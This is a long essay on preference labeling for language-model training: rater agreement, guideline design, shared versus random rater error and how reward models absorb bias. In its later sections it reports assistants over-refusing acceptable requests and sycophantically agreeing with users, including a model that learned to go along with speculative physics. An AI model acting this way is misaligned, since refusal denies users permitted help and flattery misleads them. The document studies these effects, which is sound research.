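In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each reply for helpfulness and four other qualities. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a series of improvements, and reached 0.791 in the finished dataset. One improvement was to clarify the guidelines on edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. Raters had apparently been unsure whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when scoring coherence, and kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.387 over the same period.

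The researchers made other changes along with clarifying the guidelines, so the guidelines may not explain all of these gains. When the first three raters disagreed strongly, the researchers recruited up to two more and kept only the three closest ratings. Their vendor had at least two people review every rating and removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers removed replies whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. In total, the researchers and the vendor discarded about half of all the ratings.

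In a companion dataset, filtering the labels raised measured agreement without any change to the instructions. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared two replies on a six-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. The raw kappa was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

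Such figures are hard to interpret because kappa calculated after removing disagreements mostly reflects how strictly the researchers filtered. Suppose three people chose at random from the six points, and the researchers kept only the pairs where all three choices were within two points of each other. By a rough calculation, they would remove about 72% of pairs, but kappa for the rest would be about 0.8. NVIDIA's raters were clearly not guessing, since the researchers had to remove far fewer pairs.

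The next dataset in the series has a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, and don't mention the guidelines. *Diverging Preferences* reports a much lower kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, based on the difference between the scores a rater gave to the two replies. That figure covers about 12,000 pairs, while the published dataset has 10,681, so it probably includes some disagreements that NVIDIA removed.

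Other before-and-after comparisons have similar problems. In *HarmPot* (2024), three raters per item judged how likely social media posts were to cause harm offline. Agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, but they had also merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, and added new ones. Raters who no longer have to choose between race and ethnicity will agree more often even if they don't understand the posts any better.

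### Which disagreements can a rule settle?

Raters sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, which helps explain these results. One rater may think a crude joke about a religion is hateful, while another thinks it is merely rude. If the guidelines cover such jokes, both raters can follow them, because both can see what the tweet says. Tweets in this experiment had at most 140 characters, which left less room for different readings than a long document would.

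Raters can also agree on a standard but disagree about whether a particular item meets it. The legal guidelines counted "non-routine editing of documents" as relevant, but two reviewers may still disagree about whether an email describes routine editing, since that depends on how the company normally worked. The one-sentence request also already listed alteration, destruction, retention and shredding, so the five pages of guidelines may have added little to the standard. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and another possibility is that Webber's students couldn't remember all the guidelines.

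The surgical images fit the same pattern. A rater who overlooks an instrument in a dark corner probably agrees with the other raters about what an instrument is, and a longer definition won't make it easier to see. A picture of a similar case might, because it shows the rater what to look for.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides some further evidence from physicians, who judged 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. Three physicians rated each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with a detailed codebook for each method. The experiment therefore varied how much text raters judged at once, not the length of the instructions.

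When raters labeled sentences instead of whole answers, kappa rose from 0.74 to about 0.9 for correctness but fell from 0.71 to about 0.3 for relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can compare a single sentence with medical knowledge, whereas its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low with both methods, perhaps because raters had to notice what was missing. The high kappa for correctness needs some caution, because this version of kappa doesn't correct for lopsided labels and will be high if nearly every sentence is correct. That figure also depends on the raters' expertise.

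Preference comparisons usually involve both kinds of disagreement. In the ibuprofen example, one rater may choose the long answer because it is warmer, and another may choose the short one because it is safer. A rule that puts accuracy and safety above tone would settle their disagreement only if both raters had noticed the false reassurance.

Detailed instructions should therefore help most when replies differ in ways raters can see, such as tone, length or whether the assistant refused, and less when they differ on a fact that few raters can check. Sparrow's kappa-like agreement figures, 0.53 for specific harms and 0.37 for harm in general, are consistent with this, although that experiment changed the question rather than the amount of guidance.

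### Why figures from different laboratories don't answer the question

Besides their instructions, the three assistant projects differed in almost everything that affects agreement, so their agreement figures are a poor test of the instructions.

| | Anthropic | InstructGPT | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 63% | 73% | 67% |
| Between whom | Researchers and raters | Raters | Raters |
| Number of options | 2 | 2 at a time, taken from a longer ranking | 3 |
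| Agreement expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Corrected for chance | About 0.26 | About 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Material | Conversations that the raters had started | Mostly requests from OpenAI's customers | Mostly factual questions |

The number of options raters choose from affects how often they agree by chance. After correcting for this, Sparrow's 67% agreement rate is almost level with InstructGPT's 73%.

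Agreement depends just as much on which pairs the raters compare. Suppose raters agree on 95% of pairs in which one reply is obviously better, and on 50% of pairs in which the replies are about equally good. Overall agreement will be 77% if 60% of the pairs are obvious, but 68% if only 40% are. That nine-point gap, with the same raters and instructions, is almost as large as the gap between InstructGPT and Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their sample was unusually hard, and comparisons between similar replies from the same model may often be close.

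The choice of people may matter too, since OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed more often than its screened ones.

Even rewording instructions can noticeably change how much raters agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after researchers paraphrased the guidelines, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. In the paper's own study, ten experienced freelancers scored answers under several wordings of the same instructions and still agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.80. A difference of about 0.1 between two designs could thus come from the phrasing of one sentence. The gain on hate speech was far too large to explain this way.

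To test instructions for preference raters properly, researchers would need to assign raters at random to short or long instructions and have both groups judge the same reply pairs. Several people would have to judge each pair, with no coaching beyond the written instructions, and the researchers would have to report agreement before removing any labels. It would also help to include some pairs that differ in tone and others that differ in a fact, since detailed instructions may raise agreement on the tone pairs but do little for the factual ones.

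## When does higher agreement bring labels closer to the user's interest?

Instructions can make raters agree more by clearing up confusion or by leading everyone to the same mistake, and only the first brings labels closer to the user's informed interest. A small model shows how far agreement and accuracy can diverge.

### A model of one label

Take a pair of answers, and let u be how much better answer A is than answer B for the user, given everything the user would want to know. If B is better, u is negative. A rater doesn't see u. What they perceive is

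$$u + s + e$$

and they choose A if the total is above zero. Here s is the shared error, which is the same for every rater who judges this pair. If they all overrate the warm ibuprofen answer, that is part of s. The personal noise e differs from rater to rater, and covers things like a misread sentence, a tired afternoon or a private dislike of headings.

In the model, all three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of u is 1, so an error with a variance of 1 is typically as large as the real difference between the answers. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses much the same form in a simulation, which adds normal noise to the true difference and takes the sign of the result as the label.

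Two such signals with correlation r have the same sign with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Two raters have both u and s in common, while a rater and the user have only u. Writing V_s and V_e for the variances of the two errors, the correlations are

$$r_{\text{two raters}} = \frac{1+V_s}{1+V_s+V_e} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{rater, user}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+V_s+V_e}}$$

With no shared error and V_e = 1, the correlation between raters is 1/2. Its arcsine is π/6, so they agree on 1/2 + (π/6)/π = 2/3 of pairs, or about 67%. The correlation between a rater and the user is 1/√2, so they agree on 75% of pairs. Averaging the impressions of nine raters divides V_e by nine but leaves V_s unchanged.

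The variances in this table are illustrative, not estimates from real raters. A rater "matches the user" when they choose the answer that serves the user's informed interest.

| Illustration | V_s | V_e | Two raters agree | One rater matches the user | Average of nine matches the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little guidance, no shared bias | 0 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 90% |
| Little guidance, shared bias | 1 | 1 | 73% | 70% | 74% |
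| Rulebook with a flaw | 1 | 0.25 | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| Good rulebook | 0.25 | 0.25 | 81% | 80% | 85% |

The flawed rulebook produces the highest agreement in the table, so a designer who chose between the two rulebooks on agreement alone would pick the one that gives worse labels.

Whether the flawed rulebook is worse than no rulebook depends on whether the raters already shared a bias. If they didn't, the rulebook lowers the match slightly for a single rater, from 75% to 73%, and much more for the average of nine, from 90% to 75%. If they already shared a bias of the same size, it raises the match for a single rater from 70% to 73%, because it removes some personal noise without increasing the shared error. The top two rows also show that a bias all the raters happen to share can raise agreement from 67% to 73% without any instructions.

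The accuracy of a single label depends on the sum of V_s and V_e, so a rule makes the label more accurate if it removes more personal noise than it adds shared error. With many raters per pair, averaging removes the personal noise anyway, so a rule that adds any shared error will probably make the averaged label less accurate.

Agreement limits how accurate labels can be. In this model, raters who agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, can match the user at most about 80% of the time, and only if they share no error. In one row of the table, raters also agree 73% of the time but match the user 70% of the time.

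Screening raters by agreement can also remove the most accurate one. If a person without the bias, but with as much personal noise as everyone else, joined the group in the second row, the new rater would match the user 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. But the new rater would agree with the others only 63% of the time, while the others agree with one another 73% of the time, so a company that dropped the raters with the lowest agreement would drop the new rater first.

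### Reliability and validity, noise and bias

Measurement theory calls consistency "reliability" and accuracy "validity". In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) apply both ideas to labeling. They accept agreement as one indicator of reliability but not as evidence of validity. In the model, shared error adds to the correlation between raters exactly as the truth does, so agreement can't be used to distinguish the two.

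Another kind of reliability, test-retest, measures how consistently the same rater judges the same item twice. It can help separate a rater's temporary lapses from consistent habits, but researchers rarely use it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language technology research.

Most of the annotation managers they interviewed tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, though several acknowledged that agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct. One manager was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team decided to judge longer stretches of text to increase agreement, but then a sexual remark made three times in an exchange counted only once. She pointed out that repetition matters to the people listening. The more repeatable measure left out part of what the researchers cared about, even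 though the coders hadn't become careless or biased.

Checking validity requires evidence from outside the ratings. For example, a test of discriminant validity can show whether preference labels track something they shouldn't, such as length. If raters still favour longer answers when experts consider the two equally good, length is probably part of the raters' shared error.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make a similar division in their book *Noise* (2021). They separate bias, the average error in a set of judgments, from noise, the scatter around that average, and add them as squares:

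$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

This is why reducing noise helps even when bias stays the same, as in the step from the second row of the table to the third. They compare measuring noise to looking at the back of a shooting target, where you can see how widely the shots scatter but not how far they are from the bullseye. Agreement statistics likewise measure scatter but not bias. Unlike a constant bias, the shared error in the model changes from pair to pair. A preference for longer responses favours A in one pair and B in the next, so the error can average zero over a dataset and still make many individual labels wrong.

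### What a reward model does with the errors

Companies seldom have nine people judge each pair, so most of the averaging has to happen in the reward model.

Start with errors that strike at random. Say that a share q of error-free judgments would prefer A to B, and that each label then flips with probability p. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so the observed share is

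$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = p + (1-2p)q$$

As long as p is below 1/2, the share of recorded votes for A is above one half exactly when q is, so flipped labels don't change which answer gets the majority. For example, if 70% would prefer A and 30% of labels flip, A still gets 58% of the recorded votes.

The price is data. The lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 8, a factor of 1 − 2p, or 0.4. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so near an even split it takes about

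$$\frac{1}{(1-2p)^2}$$

times as many labels to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence. That is 1.6 times as many at p = 0.1, roughly six times at p = 0.3 and 25 times at p = 0.4. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a bound with the same factor for a method that trains the assistant directly on preferences and corrects for a known flip rate.

Random flips also shrink the differences between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-point lead means that 88% of raters prefer the better answer. If 30% of labels flip, the recorded share falls to 65%, and a reward model fitted to it will learn a lead of about 0.6 points. This could matter if designers add the score to others, as Sparrow's designers did, unless they rescale it first.

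Experiments broadly support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and found that reward models mostly kept their accuracy until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped, though their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. With 30% flipped, the models retained between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because a model whose best accuracy was 70% could retain 71% of it by guessing, which is right half the time.

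Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with two reward models on Anthropic's dataset. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a routine check would probably miss. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell much faster. It halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

Shared error can reverse which response raters prefer. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but a shared error of −1 favours B. Raters with a noise variance of 1 choose A 31% of the time. If a rulebook cuts the noise variance to 0.25 but leaves the shared error unchanged, they choose A only 16% of the time. In the flip formula, p is then above 1/2, so more labels will make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about flattery.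 In its idealized analysis, the direction in which training moves the assistant depends on the direction of the raters' systematic bias.

Only some systematic errors do this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the training ratings barely affected reward models, while random relabeling made them gradually worse. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a model trained on simulated raters was fairly robust to random noise but performed poorly with raters who consistently scored too high or too low. These results may be compatible, because the second model had to predict the ratings themselves. Adding a point to every rating makes the ratings wrong but doesn't change which answer is rated higher. In preference data, a shared error does harm when it favours one answer in a pair over the other.

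### Do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes an unlimited supply of raters, each with new personal noise, but about 20 people produced most of Anthropic's data. If personal noise consists mainly of stable tastes, a reward model trained on 20 people will learn their average taste, including any differences from the user's interest that don't average out. This problem is modest with 20 raters. If V_e = 1 and there is no shared error, a reward model that learned their average taste perfectly would match the user 93% of the time, compared with 83% for three raters.

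The calculation assumes that raters' tastes are independent, which is less plausible when raters have similar backgrounds, follow the same instructions and share a chat channel. Nine raters using the flawed rulebook in the table reduce the error variance only as much as 1.2 independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that working conditions could also make raters' errors correlated, for instance if distressing tasks change what a whole team rewards. They have no data on this yet.

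Collecting one label per pair is less of a weakness than it may seem. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) showed that, with a fixed budget, labeling many items once is better than labeling fewer items several times, provided the raters are good enough. The experiments used images, but the reasoning should carry over to preference labeling when a company has plenty of pairs. The paper also estimated each worker's quality from single labels, by comparing them with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. Applied to preference raters, this method would have the drawback described earlier, because a rater who resists a common bias would disagree with the model and look like a poor worker.

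Averaging across pairs, by contrast, requires errors that follow no pattern. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta examined the rule of thumb that kappa should reach 0.8. They showed that machine learning can tolerate much less reliable labels if the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the system learns the pattern as if it were real, and its measured performance looks better than it is. A written rule about visible features of an answer, such as hedging, tends to produce patterned errors when it is wrong.

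The flip formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real noise is concentrated on hard cases, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The u + s + e model allows for this. With V_e = 1 and no shared error, raters choose the better answer 60% of the time when it is better by 0.25, and 98% of the time when it is better by 2.

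Errors on hard pairs seem to do more damage. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. Flipping the wide-gap pairs did little harm to the reward models, but flipping the narrow-gap pairs erased nearly all they had learned. Compared with training on the original labels, the smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently after the wide-gap flips and 40% after the narrow-gap flips. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which resembles raters sharing an error on hard pairs more than raters guessing at them.

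Real labels may sometimes contain such a reversal. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels improved it. Flipping random labels would not have helped, so more than half of these labels were probably wrong by the standard of the validation data.

Personal noise may not be neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated similar prompts less consistently also gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. Guidance that made those raters more consistent might therefore change the average rating as well as reduce the spread. The data don't establish which average would be closer to the truth.

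### Testing whether agreement tracks accuracy

Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov directly tested the link between agreement and accuracy at Yandex, the Russian search company (*On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment*, 2015). They had 98 people use a six-grade scale to judge how relevant printed web pages were to search queries. Colleagues with expertise in the topics, which included table tennis, medicine and chess, had already graded the pages, and the researchers treated those grades as correct.

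In the standard version, each player read a one-page description of the grades and judged a page alone. They then discussed it with a partner who had judged the same page, and called in a referee if the two couldn't agree on a grade. Players could win by matching either their partners' first judgments or the experts' judgments most often. Each of the other five versions changed some part of this setup.

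| Version | First judgments that matched a partner's | First judgments that matched the expert's | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | 44% | 0.42 |
| Players told only to agree | 53% | 45% | 0.23 |
| No discussion | 39% | 42% | 0.64 |
| Experienced assessors | 62% | 52% | 0.47 |
| Three people per page (matching the majority) | 46% | 45% | 0.72 |
| Expert moderators as referees | 42% | 42% | 0.36 |

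In every version, players who agreed more with their partners were also more accurate, to some degree. The correlation was weakest when players thought that only agreement counted. The researchers had planted two people in that group to hint that everyone should give every page the same grade, and some players admitted to guessing what their partner would say. Discussion raised accuracy by about 10 points in the standard version, but by only 4 in that group.

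Experienced assessors, who had worked under common guidelines for years, agreed significantly more often than the novices did. They were also the most accurate group, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Shared training may therefore have improved both agreement and accuracy, but agreement more.

The correlations are rough because each group had only 16 to 18 people. Even the gap between 0.23 and 0.72 could be chance. The correlations also use a stricter accuracy score than the table does, counting a correct first judgment only if the player kept it after the discussion. Nobody argued players out of a judgment that their partner shared, so part of the correlation comes from how the score is defined.

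More importantly for instruction design, these correlations compare raters who worked under the same instructions. If all the raters share an error, the less noisy ones will still agree more with others and be more accurate, so the correlation will be positive however large the shared error is. Agreement can then help a company find its careful raters, but it doesn't measure the quality of the instructions.

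Megorskaya and colleagues concluded that agreement could be the main measure of raters' quality, as long as raters know that someone will check some of their judgments against expert labels. They suggested keeping just enough expert labels to make raters feel watched, which may discourage the kind of collusion the researchers had staged. To detect an error that raters share, a company would need enough expert labels to measure accuracy, from experts who don't rely on the rulebook for their standard.

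## What do raters get wrong when they are told little?

Researchers who check raters' labels against an outside standard find that raters miss many factual errors, especially in confident answers. Raters also prefer replies that are longer, neatly formatted or in agreement with the user, although some of these preferences may reflect what users want. The studies below can't establish that light guidance causes these errors. Only one of them gave a second group more detailed instructions, a checklist of errors, for scoring the same answers, and that comparison doesn't show whether the checklist made the scores more accurate.

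### Confident answers hide their mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score language models' responses from 1 to 5, using "whatever criteria you think are important". A second group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did misrepresenting material in the request, which is a serious fault in a summary.

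In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that changed the tone of the responses. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
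|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found errors about a fifth as often as the researchers in ordinary responses, and about an eleventh as often in authoritative ones. They were most suspicious of the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest errors. The researchers checked at most about 60 responses per row, so the differences between rows are imprecise, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers in the first and third rows is too large to be chance.

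Raters also gave higher overall scores to longer responses, until the responses became repetitive, and to responses that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues caution that the link with assertiveness could run in either direction, since people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. In the ibuprofen example, the preferences for length and assertiveness both favour the wrong answer.

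### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. It then used these features to predict the raters' choices. With the other features held constant, no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences would conflict whenever a user was wrong.

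The researchers tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, so the false reply wasn't flattering them. It presumably convinced those who chose it, and they had no internet access to check it. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a failure to spot errors.

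The 2023 analysis of Anthropic's data didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is a virtue, from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of cases and the one that agreed less in 24.9%. The two replies agreed equally in the rest. When they differed, raters chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time.

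That gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 14.7 points on contested moral and interpersonal claims. It fell to 3.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. Anthropic's raters seem to have rewarded agreement mostly when it was deserved or when the question had no settled answer.

In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the overall gap was only 1.5 points, and raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to how each project collected its labels, including who the raters were and what judgment they were asked to make. But the researchers didn't vary the instructions, and the conversations and models also differed.

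### What raters favoured in each dataset

The 2023 researchers chose their 23 features in advance, so they could only find biases they had thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired replies and a language model to describe them. They estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern style and content more than accuracy.

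| Dataset | How one reply differed from the other | Change in its chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering | −14 |
| | Went along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Kept a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| | Asserted a definite opinion | −8 |
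| | Declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Gave concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| | Emphasized sustainability | −34 |
| | Used paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

These are correlations, and raters may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany each feature. Still, they show how much the preferences of lightly guided raters can vary. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 different models supplied the replies, which differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four replies meant to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. Raters can only express preferences about differences they see, so some of what looks like their taste depends on which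 replies the designers showed them.

Formatting had the largest effect in the table, but a preference for lists is hard to call a mistake, since a list may be easier to use. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs instead, and users presumably differ as well. Raters do make a mistake when they choose a tidy layout over a better answer, but these figures don't measure how often that happened.

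Raters' sensible choices can also teach a model the wrong lesson. The raters who marked down sustainability were mostly politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment probably doesn't explain their choices. In the examples, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one reply includes a lecture about renting or buying second-hand. Most people would choose the other reply, but a reward model trained on many such choices might penalize sustainability even when the user has asked about it. The same could happen with uncertainty in Anthropic's data. An early model that expressed confusion was often being unhelpful, so raters had good reason to choose the other reply. A model trained on those choices could still learn never to hedge or ask clarifying questions, such as which blood pressure tablets someone takes.

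Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether patterns of this kind carry over to a trained assistant. They compared the preferred and rejected replies in Dolci, an open preference dataset, to predict which features training would make more or less common. They then trained a model on the data. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in feature changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of request. The trained model used more decorative formatting, went along with users' speculative physics more often and scored lower on a safety test. The experiment shows what a model can learn from preference data, but it isn't evidence about human raters.

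### When the criterion is vague

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because the instructions leave the question open. In one task for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters chose the most "positive and happy" of four story continuations. They agreed with the researchers 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, which gives a kappa of about 0.17.

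Two people can share an understanding of "happy", try hard to be consistent and still choose different continuations of a story. For example, some visitors walk up to the counter of a police station. In one version a detective turns to them with a smile and wishes them good afternoon, in another a constable stands up and is obviously pleased to see them, and in a third he waves them in with twinkling eyes. The researchers noted that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts are similar. Training relies heavily on similar texts because the reward model learns from comparisons between outputs of a single model.

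The same project suggests that raters may favor copied text when a criterion is clear but slow to apply. For summaries, the researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but didn't mention copying. The trained model, which they called a "smart copier", copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

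Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries to be free of unsupported statements. But they suspected that some raters were checking accuracy by looking for copied sentences, which is much faster than comparing a paraphrase with the original. They concluded that the raters had evaluated something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

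Raters could easily have followed an instruction to penalize copying, but they would then have had to check paraphrases properly instead of relying on the shortcut. The models that paraphrased more were often wrong, and one was accurate on only 8 of 30 Reddit posts.

### OpenAI's account of under-specified instructions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI researchers blame vague instructions for some over-cautious and judgmental replies, because they leave raters to rely on their personal biases. In one of their experiments, some raters ranking replies to requests related to self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people in other countries.

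Those raters probably thought that a person in distress needed a hotline. A sentence in the instructions about users' locations might well have prevented the mistake, because the problem is easy to understand once someone points it out. But the designers would have had to anticipate it, and the researchers say that fixing such problems afterwards often means relabeling data or collecting more.

The paper's main experiment is weaker evidence about instructions. It compared a model trained on human safety labels to one trained using a language model that applied written rules. Researchers on the team judged how often each model avoided disallowed content and how often it avoided refusing acceptable requests. They combined the two percentages into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high.

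| Source of the safety training | Avoided disallowed content | Avoided refusing acceptable requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules applied by a language model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human raters also had detailed scoring guidelines, so the difference between 97.1 and 91.7 may not reflect the benefit of precise rules. The raters knew OpenAI's policies and had been labeling similar requests for several months. The two methods also differed in who did the judging, how the researchers produced the example replies and how the judgments entered training.

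The human-labeled model's over-caution had a different source, at least at first. An initial version refused every acceptable request in the test set. The researchers traced this to the data, which contained plenty of good refusals but too few examples of a refusal ranked low because the request was harmless. They repaired the data before training the version in the table, which still refused too often.

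### Which errors can a warning fix?

A warning is most likely to work against faults that are visible in the reply itself, such as a scolding tone, an evasive answer or an American phone number. The evidence is suggestive. When Anthropic told raters to prefer an open reply over an equally harmless evasive one, scores shifted in the expected direction, though Anthropic also changed rater suppliers. Anthropic's early raters tended to mark down replies that expressed uncertainty, while InstructGPT's raters, whom OpenAI had told to reward such replies, may have rewarded them too much. If so, raters respond to instructions about tone, and designers need to avoid overcorrecting.

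A checklist may also make raters give more weight to faults they have noticed. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked a response for errors and from people who hadn't. The first group's scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the first group had marked the errors themselves and would want their scores to be consistent with them.

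It is harder to stop raters' general impression of a response from affecting their specific judgments. The same researchers sometimes showed raters a model's response to a different request. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors. The instructions had asked them to judge each kind of error separately where possible, and to judge facts regardless of the request.

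Warnings work least well when a rater has to look something up. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in the first table had been told in writing to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with dead links despite a warning about invented websites. Opening a link takes seconds and no expertise, so lack of knowledge can't explain that failure.

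Time and pay are a more likely explanation. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for each pair of responses that a rater checked, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading a request and two responses and checking both for seven kinds of error. Few people could verify the facts in two product descriptions or sets of instructions in that time. A designer who wants raters to check facts probably has to ask them to do it, pay them for the time, and look at whether they did it.

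More time would help less with errors that a rater doesn't think to question, such as the false reassurance about ibuprofen. A rule to check every medical claim would cover this case if the rater can find and understand a reliable source. For more specialized questions, the company needs raters who know the subject.

Warning raters cannot fix a problem that comes from the choice of pairs. The people who rejected the lecture on second-hand clothes chose well, as did anyone who ranked a proper refusal highly. The designers need to add pairs in which sustainability is relevant or refusal is wrong, and they can also correct labels afterwards. In a dataset of public votes that often favoured unsafe replies, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 labels. This raised a reward model's accuracy on safety tests from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without measurably harming its other abilities.

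Written criteria can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge replies using criteria that either emphasized or played down supportiveness, empathy, social harmony and other values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. A small model trained on the criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately with users about three percentage points more often than one trained on the criteria that played them down. The effect was modest, and the judge wasn't human, but a designer who tells raters to reward empathy could easily cause the same problem.

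## What of the user's interest does a rulebook miss?

A bad rule, such as one that leads raters to reward flattery, does harm even if it is one sentence long. A long rulebook causes other problems, because raters forget what it says or never finish it. Designers need to know which problem they have, because shortening a rulebook won't fix a bad rule, and raters won't benefit from a corrected rule they never read.

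### Cases that the rules don't cover

Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. When the guidelines don't cover a case, a rater may use personal judgment, much as a rater with minimal instructions would, or apply the nearest rule. For example, if the rulebook requires medical answers to recommend seeing a doctor, a rater who treats removing a splinter as a medical question will mark down a good answer that leaves out that advice.

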